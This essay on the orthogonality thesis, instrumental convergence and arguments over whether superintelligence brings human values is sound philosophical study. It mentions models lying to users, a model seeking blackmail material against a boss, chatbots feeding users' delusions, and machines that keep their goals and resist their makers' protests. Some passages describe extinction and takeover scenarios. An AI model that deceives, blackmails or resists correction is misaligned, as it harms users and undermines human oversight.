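# Can advanced capability and human values come apart in a singularity?

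## What it would mean for capability and values to come apart

A technological singularity is a period in which minds more capable than human ones drive very fast technological change. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology moving ever faster, as if towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their present form. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, as the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge pointed out in a 1993 essay that Writings by Ray Kurzweil reprints as *What is the Singularity?*. For Vinge, superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity. Without them, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

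In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later put the argument into steps in *The Singularity*. He reasoned that human-level AI will arrive, AI above the human level will follow soon after, and AI far above the human level will follow soon after that, unless something like a nuclear war or an asteroid prevents it.

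Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times that, though he warned that "the sign is uncertain". A few years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand every problem of science and technology over to the machines, with either Utopia or the extermination of the human race to follow. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

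In both of those endings, the machines do the science. Some futurists nevertheless treat a civilisation's science, wealth, art and reach into space as signs that its singularity went well. Whether they are right depends on how closely capability is linked to human values, and both terms need defining first.

Capability is the power to solve problems and change the world, whatever purpose it serves, so a poisoner can be as capable as a physician. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines intelligence similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and deliberately leaves out any richer sense of being reasonable. Achievements are the products of capability, such as theorems, cities and spacecraft.

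Value preservation means that what people care about, including values they would adopt on reflection, continues to shape the future. Without the clause about reflection, the term would mean that nobody may ever change their mind. Most societies that kept slaves later came to reject slavery, and a future that held them to their earlier opinions would have preserved the wrong values. The hard cases are changes that nobody decided on. Just before the remark about the singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop prizing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Such a change would count as value preservation if people thought it over and found they cared more about something else, but not if the interest merely withered and they would have been sorry to see it go.

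### Survival, influence and worth

People who say that a singularity "went well" may mean that humans are still alive, that human values still shape what happens, or only that something worthwhile exists, by whatever standard is the right one. These meanings are easy to confuse because so far we have not needed to choose between them. For as long as people have existed, their values have influenced events. After a singularity, some of the three could be true without the others, and the table gives a future for each combination that matters to the dispute.

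| The future | Do people survive? | Do their values shape events? | Does something worthwhile exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People govern a rich world with machines that answer to them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines keep people in comfort, as a good reserve keeps its animals, and make every decision themselves | Yes | No | Yes |
| A machine keeps a few thousand miserable people as laboratory specimens | Yes | No | No |
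| Humanity dies out, and machines that share its values go on with friendship, music and law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity dies out, and machines that feel nothing tend its gardens and museums as instructed | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Humanity dies out, and its successors lead rich lives devoted to things no human cared about | No | No | Perhaps |
| A machine turns everything within reach into paperclips | No | No | No |

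The well-kept dependants are the case most likely to be mistaken for one in which human values survive, because people are healthy and well housed and the civilisation around them is brilliant. A fair test of their influence is whether events would have gone differently if people had wanted something else. If the machines keep humans for reasons of their own, as a collector keeps orchids, the answer is no. But if the machines are kind because people succeeded in building them that way, and would have acted otherwise had people's considered wishes been different, then human values still shape events even though no living person gives orders. In that case, the "No" in the table should become at least a partial "Yes". It would probably stay partial, because people also care about running their own affairs, and a pampered population has lost that. Values can therefore be preserved to different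 degrees, whereas the survival of the species is mostly all or nothing.

Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans after a singularity: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people would control only an enclave. Inferiority is roughly the dependants' position, and it may not last, because living alongside minds that run so much faster than ours could soon lead to our extinction. Integration means joining the machines, and one way to do that is to become an upload, a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed copy of a human brain.

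Uploading makes even the survival column contentious. Chalmers prefers gradual uploading, which he counts as a form of survival. Someone who thinks the original person dies in the process would say that, in a world where everyone had uploaded, humans were extinct and only close copies remained. This disagreement matters less for values, since the copy would start with a human's motives, but Bostrom cautions that the uploading procedure or later enhancement could corrupt an upload's goals.

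The last column is the hardest to fill in, as readers on the forum LessWrong found when discussing Chalmers's paper. One suggested that Martians would find worth in a Martian future. A reply agreed, but added that a machine that wants paperclips would likewise find worth in a future full of paperclips. The replies also made the more useful point that humans can value all sorts of things that aren't human. A person today might sincerely be glad that an interesting Martian civilisation exists, but that would not mean human values had shaped it, so a future can have a "Yes" in the last column and a "No" in the one before. The reverse may be true of the silent gardens and museums, where human wishes explain everything that happens but there may be nobody for whom any of it is good. Whether there is depends largely on whether the machines have experiences, and in 1965 Good was already asking whether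 a machine could feel pain.

Any of these futures might be temporary unless something, such as a singleton, holds it in place. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone comes to enforce, and it could be good, bad or neutral. Today a badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its rivals or copy a neighbour that is doing better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might make one permanently stable. A permanent dictatorship also shows that the middle column leaves open whose values count, since the future would reflect the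 dictator's values and hardly anyone else's. If mind control then made the subjects agree with the dictator, their agreement would not be evidence of what they would have valued on reflection, because the regime would have produced it.

### Possible, probable, visible

"Capability and values come apart" can mean three things. The first is that a civilisation could have all the achievements without the values. The second is that a singularity would probably turn out this way. The third is that an observer could not tell from a civilisation's achievements whether it had the values. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as support for all three.

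The best-known statement of the possibility claim is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The "almost" allows for exceptions such as a brilliant mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which Bostrom notes might not stay brilliant for long. The thesis concerns which minds could exist, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to create an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

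Accents show how something can be possible but improbable. Fluency in a language doesn't require a particular accent, and actors change theirs for work. Yet a child who grows up in Glasgow will very likely have a Glaswegian accent, because children learn the language and the accent from the same people.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, thinks something similar about minds. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Alfour and davidad, 2026), he explains that he once took AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic ability and moral ability can separate. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and nobody needed to teach it to care about anyone. Dalrymple still fully accepts the possibility claim, that the two can separate, but he now thinks the likelihood claim is false. He believes the most efficient way to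 acquire strategic ability involves learning practically all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them, which makes it much easier to get a system that acts well. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with him, gives his probability of an AI catastrophe as 5%.

Dalrymple may be wrong about the odds. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, argues that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered any general concept of goodness, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar circumstances. He complains that the models regularly lie to him, and Dalrymple concedes that they often try to deceive their users. But they are disagreeing about what training tends to produce, which can't be settled by showing that a paperclip machine could exist. Nor does a well-behaved chatbot show that such a machine is impossible.

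The detection claim is about proxies. A proxy is something observable that people use as a sign of something else that is harder to observe, as economic historians use the height of army recruits as a sign of how well children ate. How good a proxy is depends on a comparison. In terms of odds:

*odds that values survived, after seeing the achievement = odds before × (chance of the achievement if values survived ÷ chance of it if they did not)*

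If ninety of a hundred singularities preserve human values, and all hundred go on to settle other stars, an observer who sees one of these settlements should be 90% confident that human values survived there. The observer should have been just as confident before looking, because settlement is equally likely whether or not values survive. A futurist who cites the settlements as proof that values survived is therefore probably right about the conclusion, but the settlements are not evidence for it.

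In a grimmer case, only ten of the hundred civilisations preserve human values, and people win lawsuits against the machines that run the economy only in those ten. An observer who comes across such a verdict knows that this civilisation is one of the ten. One can therefore be pessimistic about the likely outcome and optimistic about detecting it, or the reverse. Instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as knowledge and resources, would make detection hard in general. It pushes the fraction towards one for any achievement that is useful whatever one wants.

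### Five positions on the link

The rest of the dispute is over how strong the link is and which of the three outcomes should matter. From 1999 to 2012, Dalrymple held that a mind superhuman in every other kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. Bostrom is the standard source for the opposing view, that a mind could achieve practically anything without caring about people. He also gives a reason to fear that competition could leave the achievements without the people, since he sees no firm ground for assuming that evolutionary pressures always lead to desirable results. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, represents those who would welcome AI successors and care more about what they achieve than about whether human values prevail. Dalrymple has changed his mind more than once and now thinks the link depends on how the minds are made.

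## The view that greater intelligence brings better values

Dalrymple once believed that a mind superhuman at every other kind of thinking would be superhuman at morality too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, believed the same when he was young. If their earlier view is right, a civilisation's science is good evidence about its values, because anyone clever enough to do the science would also be clever enough to be good.

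People have defended this view with at least three arguments. Kantian philosophers appeal to moral truth, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel to what it takes to understand an instruction, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen to how much searching a mind without values would have to do. These arguments share hardly any premises, so refuting one does not refute the others. They would also lead to quite different futures if they were correct.

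### Moral truth

The argument from reason is much older than computers. A version of it for machines appeared in *What might superintelligences value?*, on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), which sets the followers of David Hume against those of Immanuel Kant. Humeans think that beliefs answer to the world and desires do not. Someone who believes it is raining on a dry day is mistaken, but someone who wants rain on a dry day is only unlucky. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so learning more about the world should change what one wants. Their argument runs:

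1. Some things are worth wanting or doing and others are not, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A mind that understands the universe well enough will discover which are which.
3. A rational mind that discovers this will come to want what is worth wanting.
4. Therefore, the values of rational minds that know enough will converge.

The case for the second premise starts from the claim, which Humeans accept, that every rational agent wants knowledge because it helps with everything else. A superintelligence would find human science shallow and keep looking. It might find a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why the universe exists, and people can't confidently rule these out until they understand the universe themselves. A discovery like that sometimes leads a person to enter a monastery, and a machine that can reprogram itself could change much more than a person can.

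Humeans reply that superintelligence might grow out of programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, playing the stock market or comforting lonely people, and that it would be ridiculous to expect all of these to want the same things. A machine might also be very good at achieving its goals without being rational in Kant's sense, in which case nothing would make its values converge with those of other machines. Kantians answer that the machines people most want to build could not be like that. To look after us reliably, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have a goal thwarted or a friendship go wrong. That understanding would make it a rational agent, so the Kantian argument would apply to it.

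The third premise is the most doubtful. A reader called Joe objected in a comment on the essay that Hume never denied that facts can change desires. If you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass contains petrol, you no longer want to drink it. This discovery changes your desire for what is in the glass, but not your desire for gin. Similarly, a paperclip machine that learned its wire was brittle would change its supplier and keep making paperclips. The argument needs a discovery that changes the desire for gin itself, such as the discovery that gin is not worth wanting, but many drinkers have discovered this and kept drinking.

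In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström set out the assumptions behind this view. He was responding to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who hoped that a generally intelligent machine would work out that it ought not to kill everyone, and act accordingly. Häggström argued that this depends on three assumptions: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute internalism as much as realism. Häggström allows that all three assumptions may turn out to be true, although he is highly sceptical of realism.

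An internalist can defend the third premise by saying that anyone who remains unmoved by a moral truth has not really grasped it, but this weakens the second premise. A machine might predict every verdict a good person would give, and explain the reasons better, yet feel no pull towards acting on them. By the internalist's standard, it wouldn't know right from wrong. It could still design reactors and run an army, because neither requires that kind of knowledge. If "knowing" means something less demanding, a capable mind probably would know the moral truths, but its motive to act on them would have to come from something else. In people, that motive seems to come largely from sympathy, upbringing and the fear of disgrace. A machine would have these only if its makers or its training had put them there.

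Kant's own defence is different. As Joe pointed out, Kantians think that anything that acts for reasons has already accepted the moral law, so they do not regard commitment to it as an ordinary desire that knowledge might produce. Few philosophers outside the Kantian tradition find this convincing. Joe added that the law is purely formal, so it does not give an agent any particular goal. A machine that obeyed it would have to respect certain prohibitions but could otherwise fill the galaxy with whatever it liked.

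*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers whether AIs that acted morally would be good for humans. Kantian machines would treat every being capable of reason as an end and never merely as a means, so they would be obliged not to lie to humans or kill them, but they would not have to care whether humans flourished. Utilitarian machines would want to promote happiness, but not necessarily human happiness, and they might find something else that took fewer resources to make happy. Anyone who expects greater intelligence to make AI safe must therefore also assume that the true morality is good for humans when AIs apply it. The paper concludes that it would be "folly" to stake humanity's future on all the necessary premises.

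Even people who welcome convergence admit that humans would not control the outcome. *Against Coercion* (2026), a recent defence, compares moral truths to mathematical ones and sees "a decent chance" that humans and AIs would agree about them. But an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would reject any imposed values that treated it as a mere tool. The Oxford essay suggests that superintelligences might even discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant. A machine designed to be friendly might then realise that we do not matter and reluctantly disregard us, leaving us worse off than if we had let it keep its original desires.

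It is not obvious that this would be a failure of value preservation, because the term covers values that people would adopt on reflection. If all rational beings converge on the same values, humans who thought for long enough would reach the machine's conclusion too, and would set humanity aside if they were in its position. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the fourth step. Humans might converge with one another because they start from similar natures, while machines arrive at different values.

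A kinder moral truth would still leave out most of what people care about. It is hard to believe that any moral fact favours brass bands or the Welsh language. A morally perfect civilisation would look after these for as long as somebody wanted them, but would have no reason to bring them back after everyone who loved them had gone. So even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that greater intelligence brings the correct values. How many of our own values these include depends on how much of the moral truth we already have.

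### Knowing what the makers meant

Loosemore and Goertzel try to get to human values without any moral truths. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a family of stories about machines that take their instructions literally. In one, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it rewires everybody's brain so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In another, programmers teach a machine to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, and it covers the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that the second machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument, and Goertzel added a claim about what would happen afterwards:

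1. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would understand what its makers meant by their instructions, and would know that its own reasoning can go wrong.
2. To carry out a plan like the one with the jars, it would have to ignore overwhelming evidence that the plan was a mistake.
3. A machine that ignored such evidence would have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become clever.
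4. Therefore, a machine that becomes that clever will act on what its makers meant.
5. If it also takes care when improving itself, its values will grow in much the way that human values would have grown.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel quotes an exchange about the third premise. Kaj Sotala, summarising Loosemore, imagined a machine that stacks blocks on request, turns off the lights, writes a sonnet and explains why "a spring day" would not scan in the first line. To interpret "maximise human happiness" as a request for a dopamine drip, this machine would have to ignore a huge amount of what it knew about people's intentions, and it would surely have failed the earlier tests. Loosemore preferred to run the example in reverse. If the machine would act against what it knows a request means, it should also write a sonnet when asked to stack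 blocks, and turn off the lights when asked for a sonnet. It would explain each time that its planner had judged this to be optimal, and nobody would be afraid of it.

Loosemore calls the flaw in these imaginary machines the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its answer may depend on where it had to cut a long search short. Yet in the stories, it treats its conclusion as beyond question even while its programmers explain that a bug produced it. Loosemore considers this a contradiction at the core of the machine that would spread through everything it knew. He stresses that his argument requires the machine only to be consistent, not to share our morals.

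Readers on LessWrong, where Loosemore also posted the essay as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thought he had missed the point. Suppose the programmers try to define benevolence and write B001 when they meant B002. One reader wrote that a superintelligence will see the difference at once, but asked why a machine with the goal of maximising B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Another comment, preserved as *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explained that Yudkowsky does not imagine a machine that is certain it is right. He expects it to listen to its makers' protests and understand that they now regard the goal as a mistake, but it "just won't care."

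The sonnet example fails because an agent can work around what people mean in one case without ignoring it in general. A good tax lawyer uses an understanding of what the legislature meant by a clause to find a way round it, but still responds normally to everyday requests. Similarly, a machine devoted to B001 would stack blocks properly for as long as doing so served B001. Its good behaviour in training therefore shows only that B001 and the intended goal led to the same actions there. The two goals might lead to different actions much later, when the machine could do something that nobody had been in a position to ask for.

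Loosemore's main answer is that designers could build machines differently, with checking code that compares each plan with what the programmers intended and makes the final decision on whether to proceed. Yudkowsky had considered this idea but feared that the machine might satisfy its checking code by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore found this baffling, because a machine that must check before it acts would also have to check before rewiring anyone. It would skip the check only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, which they don't have to do.

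He also rejects the kind of machine the stories assume, in which a written goal and a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) control everything. In the alternative, which he calls swarm relaxation, behaviour emerges from many weak constraints acting together, so no single faulty one can take over. He counts about seven billion general intelligences of this kind, namely people, and none of the other. When a reader asked what would happen if the designers got friendliness only 90% right, he replied that, past a certain point, such a system would notice itself straying from its specified course and correct itself.

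These are reasonable engineering proposals, and large neural networks do look more like a swarm than like a list of axioms. But the proposals change the claim from intelligence producing good behaviour to designers producing it with help from intelligence. Loosemore more or less accepts this. Asked about an AI that nobody had tried to give empathy, he said the case was uninteresting, like a bridge whose designers had not tried to find materials that would bear a person's weight. His seven billion examples are not very reassuring either, since people understand one another's wishes and frustrate them every day. A commenter also argued that if a machine corrects one of its own goals for a reason, that reason must depend on a higher goal. Somebody has to supply that higher goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what the words mean.

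Goertzel states his conditions more carefully. His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. If its teachers consistently train it in human values through real interaction with people, and it has little computing power to spare, he thinks it will very likely adopt those values. He reasons that having human values would be easier than faking them. Lies soon become complicated, and people who live for years in a foreign culture often come to adopt it sincerely. The brain seems to save effort in a similar way, by simulating other people with the same machinery it uses to run itself.

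He admits that this may hold for some designs and not for others. The condition about computing power matters even more, because a shortage of computing power is one of the first things a singularity would remove. There is also a third possibility besides having human values and faking them, which is that the machine sincerely holds values close enough to ours to pass every lesson. It would then have no lies to maintain.

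In his Value Evolution Thesis, which covers what happens beyond the human level, Goertzel compares an AI with human values that improves itself cautiously, studying each change and reversing the bad ones, with a population of people who upgrade their own brains with the same care. If both the AI and the people believe that a mind can move from one physical medium to another and remain the same mind, he expects the two processes to lead to much the same range of future minds. He also expects the eventual values to differ radically from ours. Each version would be acceptable to the one before, but the last might seem "bizarre, outrageous or incomprehensible" to the first, as we might to cavemen.

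This is close to value drift, a gradual change in what an agent or society aims at without a decision to change it. Here someone decides on each step, but nobody chooses the final outcome. Goertzel isn't worried, because human values would have changed without any AI, and he regards the path humans would have taken as the only sensible standard. That standard is fair for anyone who trusts that path. He considers the possibility that tiny initial differences will grow until the machines end up far from where humans would have gone. He replies that such differences would scatter different groups of humans just as widely, so the range of outcomes for machines could still match the range for humans. But if both ranges are that wide, a match doesn't show whether any particular future keeps what people care about. He also suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on "Joy, Growth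 and Choice", but concedes that these are abstract enough to include many ways of life we would find abhorrent.

Goertzel calls both theses vaguely stated and only weakly justified, but he thinks the opposing theses are no better supported. In a follow-up, *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he speculated about how both would apply to OpenCog, his own AI platform, which was only partly built. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, he complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the dangers of one design, the reward-maximiser, as dangers of AI in general, and often talk as if showing that a disaster is possible shows that it is likely. This is a good objection to anyone who treats the possibility claim as a forecast, but it gives no reason to expect that an intelligent machine will be friendly whatever its makers do. The argument shows only that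 intelligence brings competence, including competence at understanding us. A machine that is also soundly designed and patiently taught may hold human values for a while before they change into something else.

### The frame problem

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a mind without values could not be intelligent. He begins from the frame problem, the difficulty of telling what matters in a situation without first examining everything that might. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. Finding the best first move by checking every possible game would therefore mean checking 30^60 games, roughly 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what could happen next.

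A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might try to eliminate every obstacle to that goal. Termites could eat the factory's wooden beams, so it would replace them with metal, which can rust, and then with concrete, which can also rot. It would still have to account for floods, blackouts, nesting birds, computer viruses and every living human, as well as how its precautions affect one another. Heylighen concludes that the machine would never finish, and that it is astronomically unlikely to become ready to exterminate anybody.

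Animals manage because evolution has done most of the sorting for them. By values, Heylighen means systematic preferences of any kind, so a dislike of bitter tastes is one. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has no need to work out what would happen if it swallowed. Following Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, he calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they eliminate the bad move before natural selection eliminates the animal. Sight works in a similar way. It picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. His argument can be set out as follows:

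1. Any real situation offers far more courses of action than any computer could examine.
2. An intelligence therefore needs values that pick out in advance the few that deserve attention.
3. Language models get their values from human writing, along with their knowledge.
4. Therefore, intelligence and human values are not separate in language models, and the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

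A language model, trained on billions of human documents, generates text by repeatedly predicting what would plausibly come next. It will continue "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong" and practically never with "a type of motor sport", because hardly anyone has written that. This prediction makes its answers decent as well as relevant. If a user asked for a way to maximise paperclip production, a very clever model might know how to make paperclips out of living tissue, but Heylighen sees zero chance that it would propose human flesh as a raw material, unless it picked up the idea from commentaries on Bostrom. Developers could force a single utility function on the model, but he thinks this would make it less intelligent by overriding the selectors that narrow its search.

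Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades without examining 10^88 games, and AlphaZero learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself. AlphaZero has values in Heylighen's broad sense, since it systematically prefers some positions to others, but these values all serve the fixed aim of winning and don't concern people. So a mind may need preferences to guide its search, but they can be about anything and can serve one overriding goal.

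Heylighen would answer that tricks for chess do not carry over to other problems, and that the real world is open-ended, unlike a chessboard. That is true of chess tricks, but a machine with wide experience could develop a sense of what matters in construction, banking and the weather, and judge all of it by how it affected paperclips. It also doesn't have to find the best plan. Genghis Khan conquered an empire from northern China to the Caspian Sea without listing everything that might go wrong. If a machine couldn't pursue paperclips because it couldn't foresee every obstacle, it couldn't pursue human welfare either.

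The third premise is stronger, and Heylighen explains how human values get into a machine, which Loosemore did not. But he overestimates how decent human writing is. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or embezzlement, yet crime novels contain such plans. To predict text well, a model has to learn what villains would say as well as what decent people would say, and the context determines which it produces.

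He accepts that users can talk models out of their guardrails, the training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. He also describes a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the boss, and he wants guardrails against that too. Even if a model's sense of the plausible rules out paperclips made of flesh without any special training, it doesn't rule out blackmail, because people do blackmail each other and write about it. A filter for plausibility would also miss other wicked behavior, much of which is ordinary.

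Of the three arguments, Heylighen's comes closest to showing that AI would have human values, though these would be the values of people who wrote things down, weighted by how much they wrote. He also cites early findings that models that are better at reasoning are also better at moral reasoning. But by his own account the models have only "acquired preferences", which don't persist outside their exchanges with users the way an animal's values do. He offers this as reassurance, because a system with no drive of its own has no wish to dominate anyone. But if human values are to go on shaping the future, something has to maintain them when no human is there to prompt it. Heylighen doesn't expect that situation to arise. He doubts that AI could improve itself into a godlike intellect without fresh contact with the world, and foresees people and machines thinking together in a "Global Brain".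 We can therefore learn little from his argument about a civilisation that no longer has people in it.

### Useful values need not be kind

The values that make a search manageable depend on what selected them, and they include kindness only if it helped. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind and naked, has an excellent sense of relevance, which it uses to find the other eggs in the nest and push them out. Heylighen's own account of evolution explains why, since he holds that natural selection promotes selfishness and leads an organism to see others first as rivals. He traces wars, coups and poisonings to the same source. He believes that AI is safe from selfishness because people select it for being useful to them. But that selection makes it eager to please, which isn't the same as being kind, and he mentions users who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their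 delusions.

One hope for natural agreement between humans and AIs, described in *Against Coercion*, is that the machines will adopt the moral values that evolved in humans. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that does nearly this for entirely selfish reasons. Suppose the machine promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can see this in advance, so she has no reason to treat it well. But if the machine visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise becomes painful to it, Alice can trust it, and it does better even by the standard of its old goals.

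They tell a story in which a paperclip machine applies this reasoning to the people who might switch it off. It first gives its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. Then it realises that everyone else will fear it, and divides its concern equally between paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. The change is sincere, so when the machine becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. In this story, greater intelligence brings better values without depending on any moral truth.

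The change worked because the machine was weak when it made it, and because people could see at least part of its code. Miller and colleagues note that a machine which is already by far the most powerful agent has no reason to alter its goals for anyone, and that the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. Later in their story, the machine spreads to other galaxies and meets thousands of equally powerful rivals, all competing for limited resources. Each can gain a slight advantage by replacing a little more of what it originally wanted with goals that influence the others. The survivors end up with almost identical values, close to the best possible for surviving among such rivals. The machine now cares only slightly about paperclips, and presumably only slightly about humanity, to which it once gave a third of its concern.

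## The view that a mind can achieve anything without caring about people

Yudkowsky wrote much of the case against the idea that intelligence brings goodness, but as a young man he had based his plans on that idea. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls growing up convinced that scientists and engineers were the good side in a long fight with people who opposed vaccination and steam engines. He distrusted anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were denying the obvious. He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that superintelligence "would necessarily imply supermorality", as he wrote in an essay on the site Read the Sequences.

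He also argued that building a superintelligence made sense whether or not real moral values existed. If they did, the superintelligence would probably discover them. If they didn't, a world in which it killed everybody would be no worse than the present one. But people can care about staying alive even if there are no moral truths. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, from the same collection, Yudkowsky says his mistake was taking "a mysterious view of morality".

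By 2001 he thought that designers should make AI friendly on purpose, but only as a precaution, since he still wasn't sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to something like paperclips. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also on Read the Sequences, a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. He had been contrasting natural selection, which is blind, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. For the story, he needed a third case, a physical effect that involved no mind but forced a certain outcome, along with whatever had to happen first. Comparing the three, he saw that each steers the future into a narrow range of the possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

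The new term helped because the word "goal" makes people imagine somebody who has the goal and might tire of it or come to doubt it. Natural selection has no mind, yet it produced the eye without intending sight, and wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive without being able to pity the caterpillars. Yudkowsky began to picture an AI in the same way, as a process with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the world toward different outcomes.

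He then concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would definitely have wiped out humanity, and for no purpose, a flaw he had taken six years to notice. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have converted everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. These tools would have provided more energy and computing power than any human civilisation has ever had.

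### Any goal will do

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, sets out the argument he eventually settled on. Suppose some strange aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high answer. We would also remember to eat, because starving people make few paperclips. If a mind can do this thinking for money, another mind could do the same thinking and carry out the best plan for no money at all, simply because it wants paperclips. Such a mind would follow a rule like this:

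*choose the plan with the highest expected score, where expected score = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (chance of the outcome under that plan × score of the outcome)*

The paperclip maker's score is the number of paperclips. It uses everything it knows about physics, markets and people to estimate the chances of different outcomes. If its score were the number of happy children instead, none of that knowledge would have to change.

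The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only that a highly capable mind that doesn't care about people could exist. In the strong form, such a mind also need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself. On this view, pursuing a goal is only as hard as the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, no matter how much we were paid to do it. The strong form would be false if a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake had to stay a little stupid to avoid noticing how pointless they are. A mind that made paperclips for pay would not have this handicap and could make them more effectively.

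Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Kantians are right about reason. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make a machine powerful. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that the ability to achieve goals is only one of a family of definitions of intelligence, and anyone may prefer a richer one. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can enclose a star to collect its energy, refusing to call it intelligent will not make it less able to do so.

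The philosopher Stuart Armstrong tried to extend the argument from minds that could exist to minds that humans could build. His *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* first shows that superintelligent agents with practically any goal are possible, both in theory, with unlimited computing power, and in the physical world. It then argues that if humans can build an AI of human intelligence, they can build one with any of a very broad range of goals. Finally, it extends this claim to every superintelligence that humans could build, directly or through other machines.

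The thesis leaves open which goals are likely. It also offers some hope, since it implies that a kind machine could be as capable as any other. Yudkowsky mainly uses it to argue that people could build a nice AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

### The paperclip maker's career

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A mind that wanted only paperclips would therefore spend most of its time on these, and would achieve a great deal by doing so.

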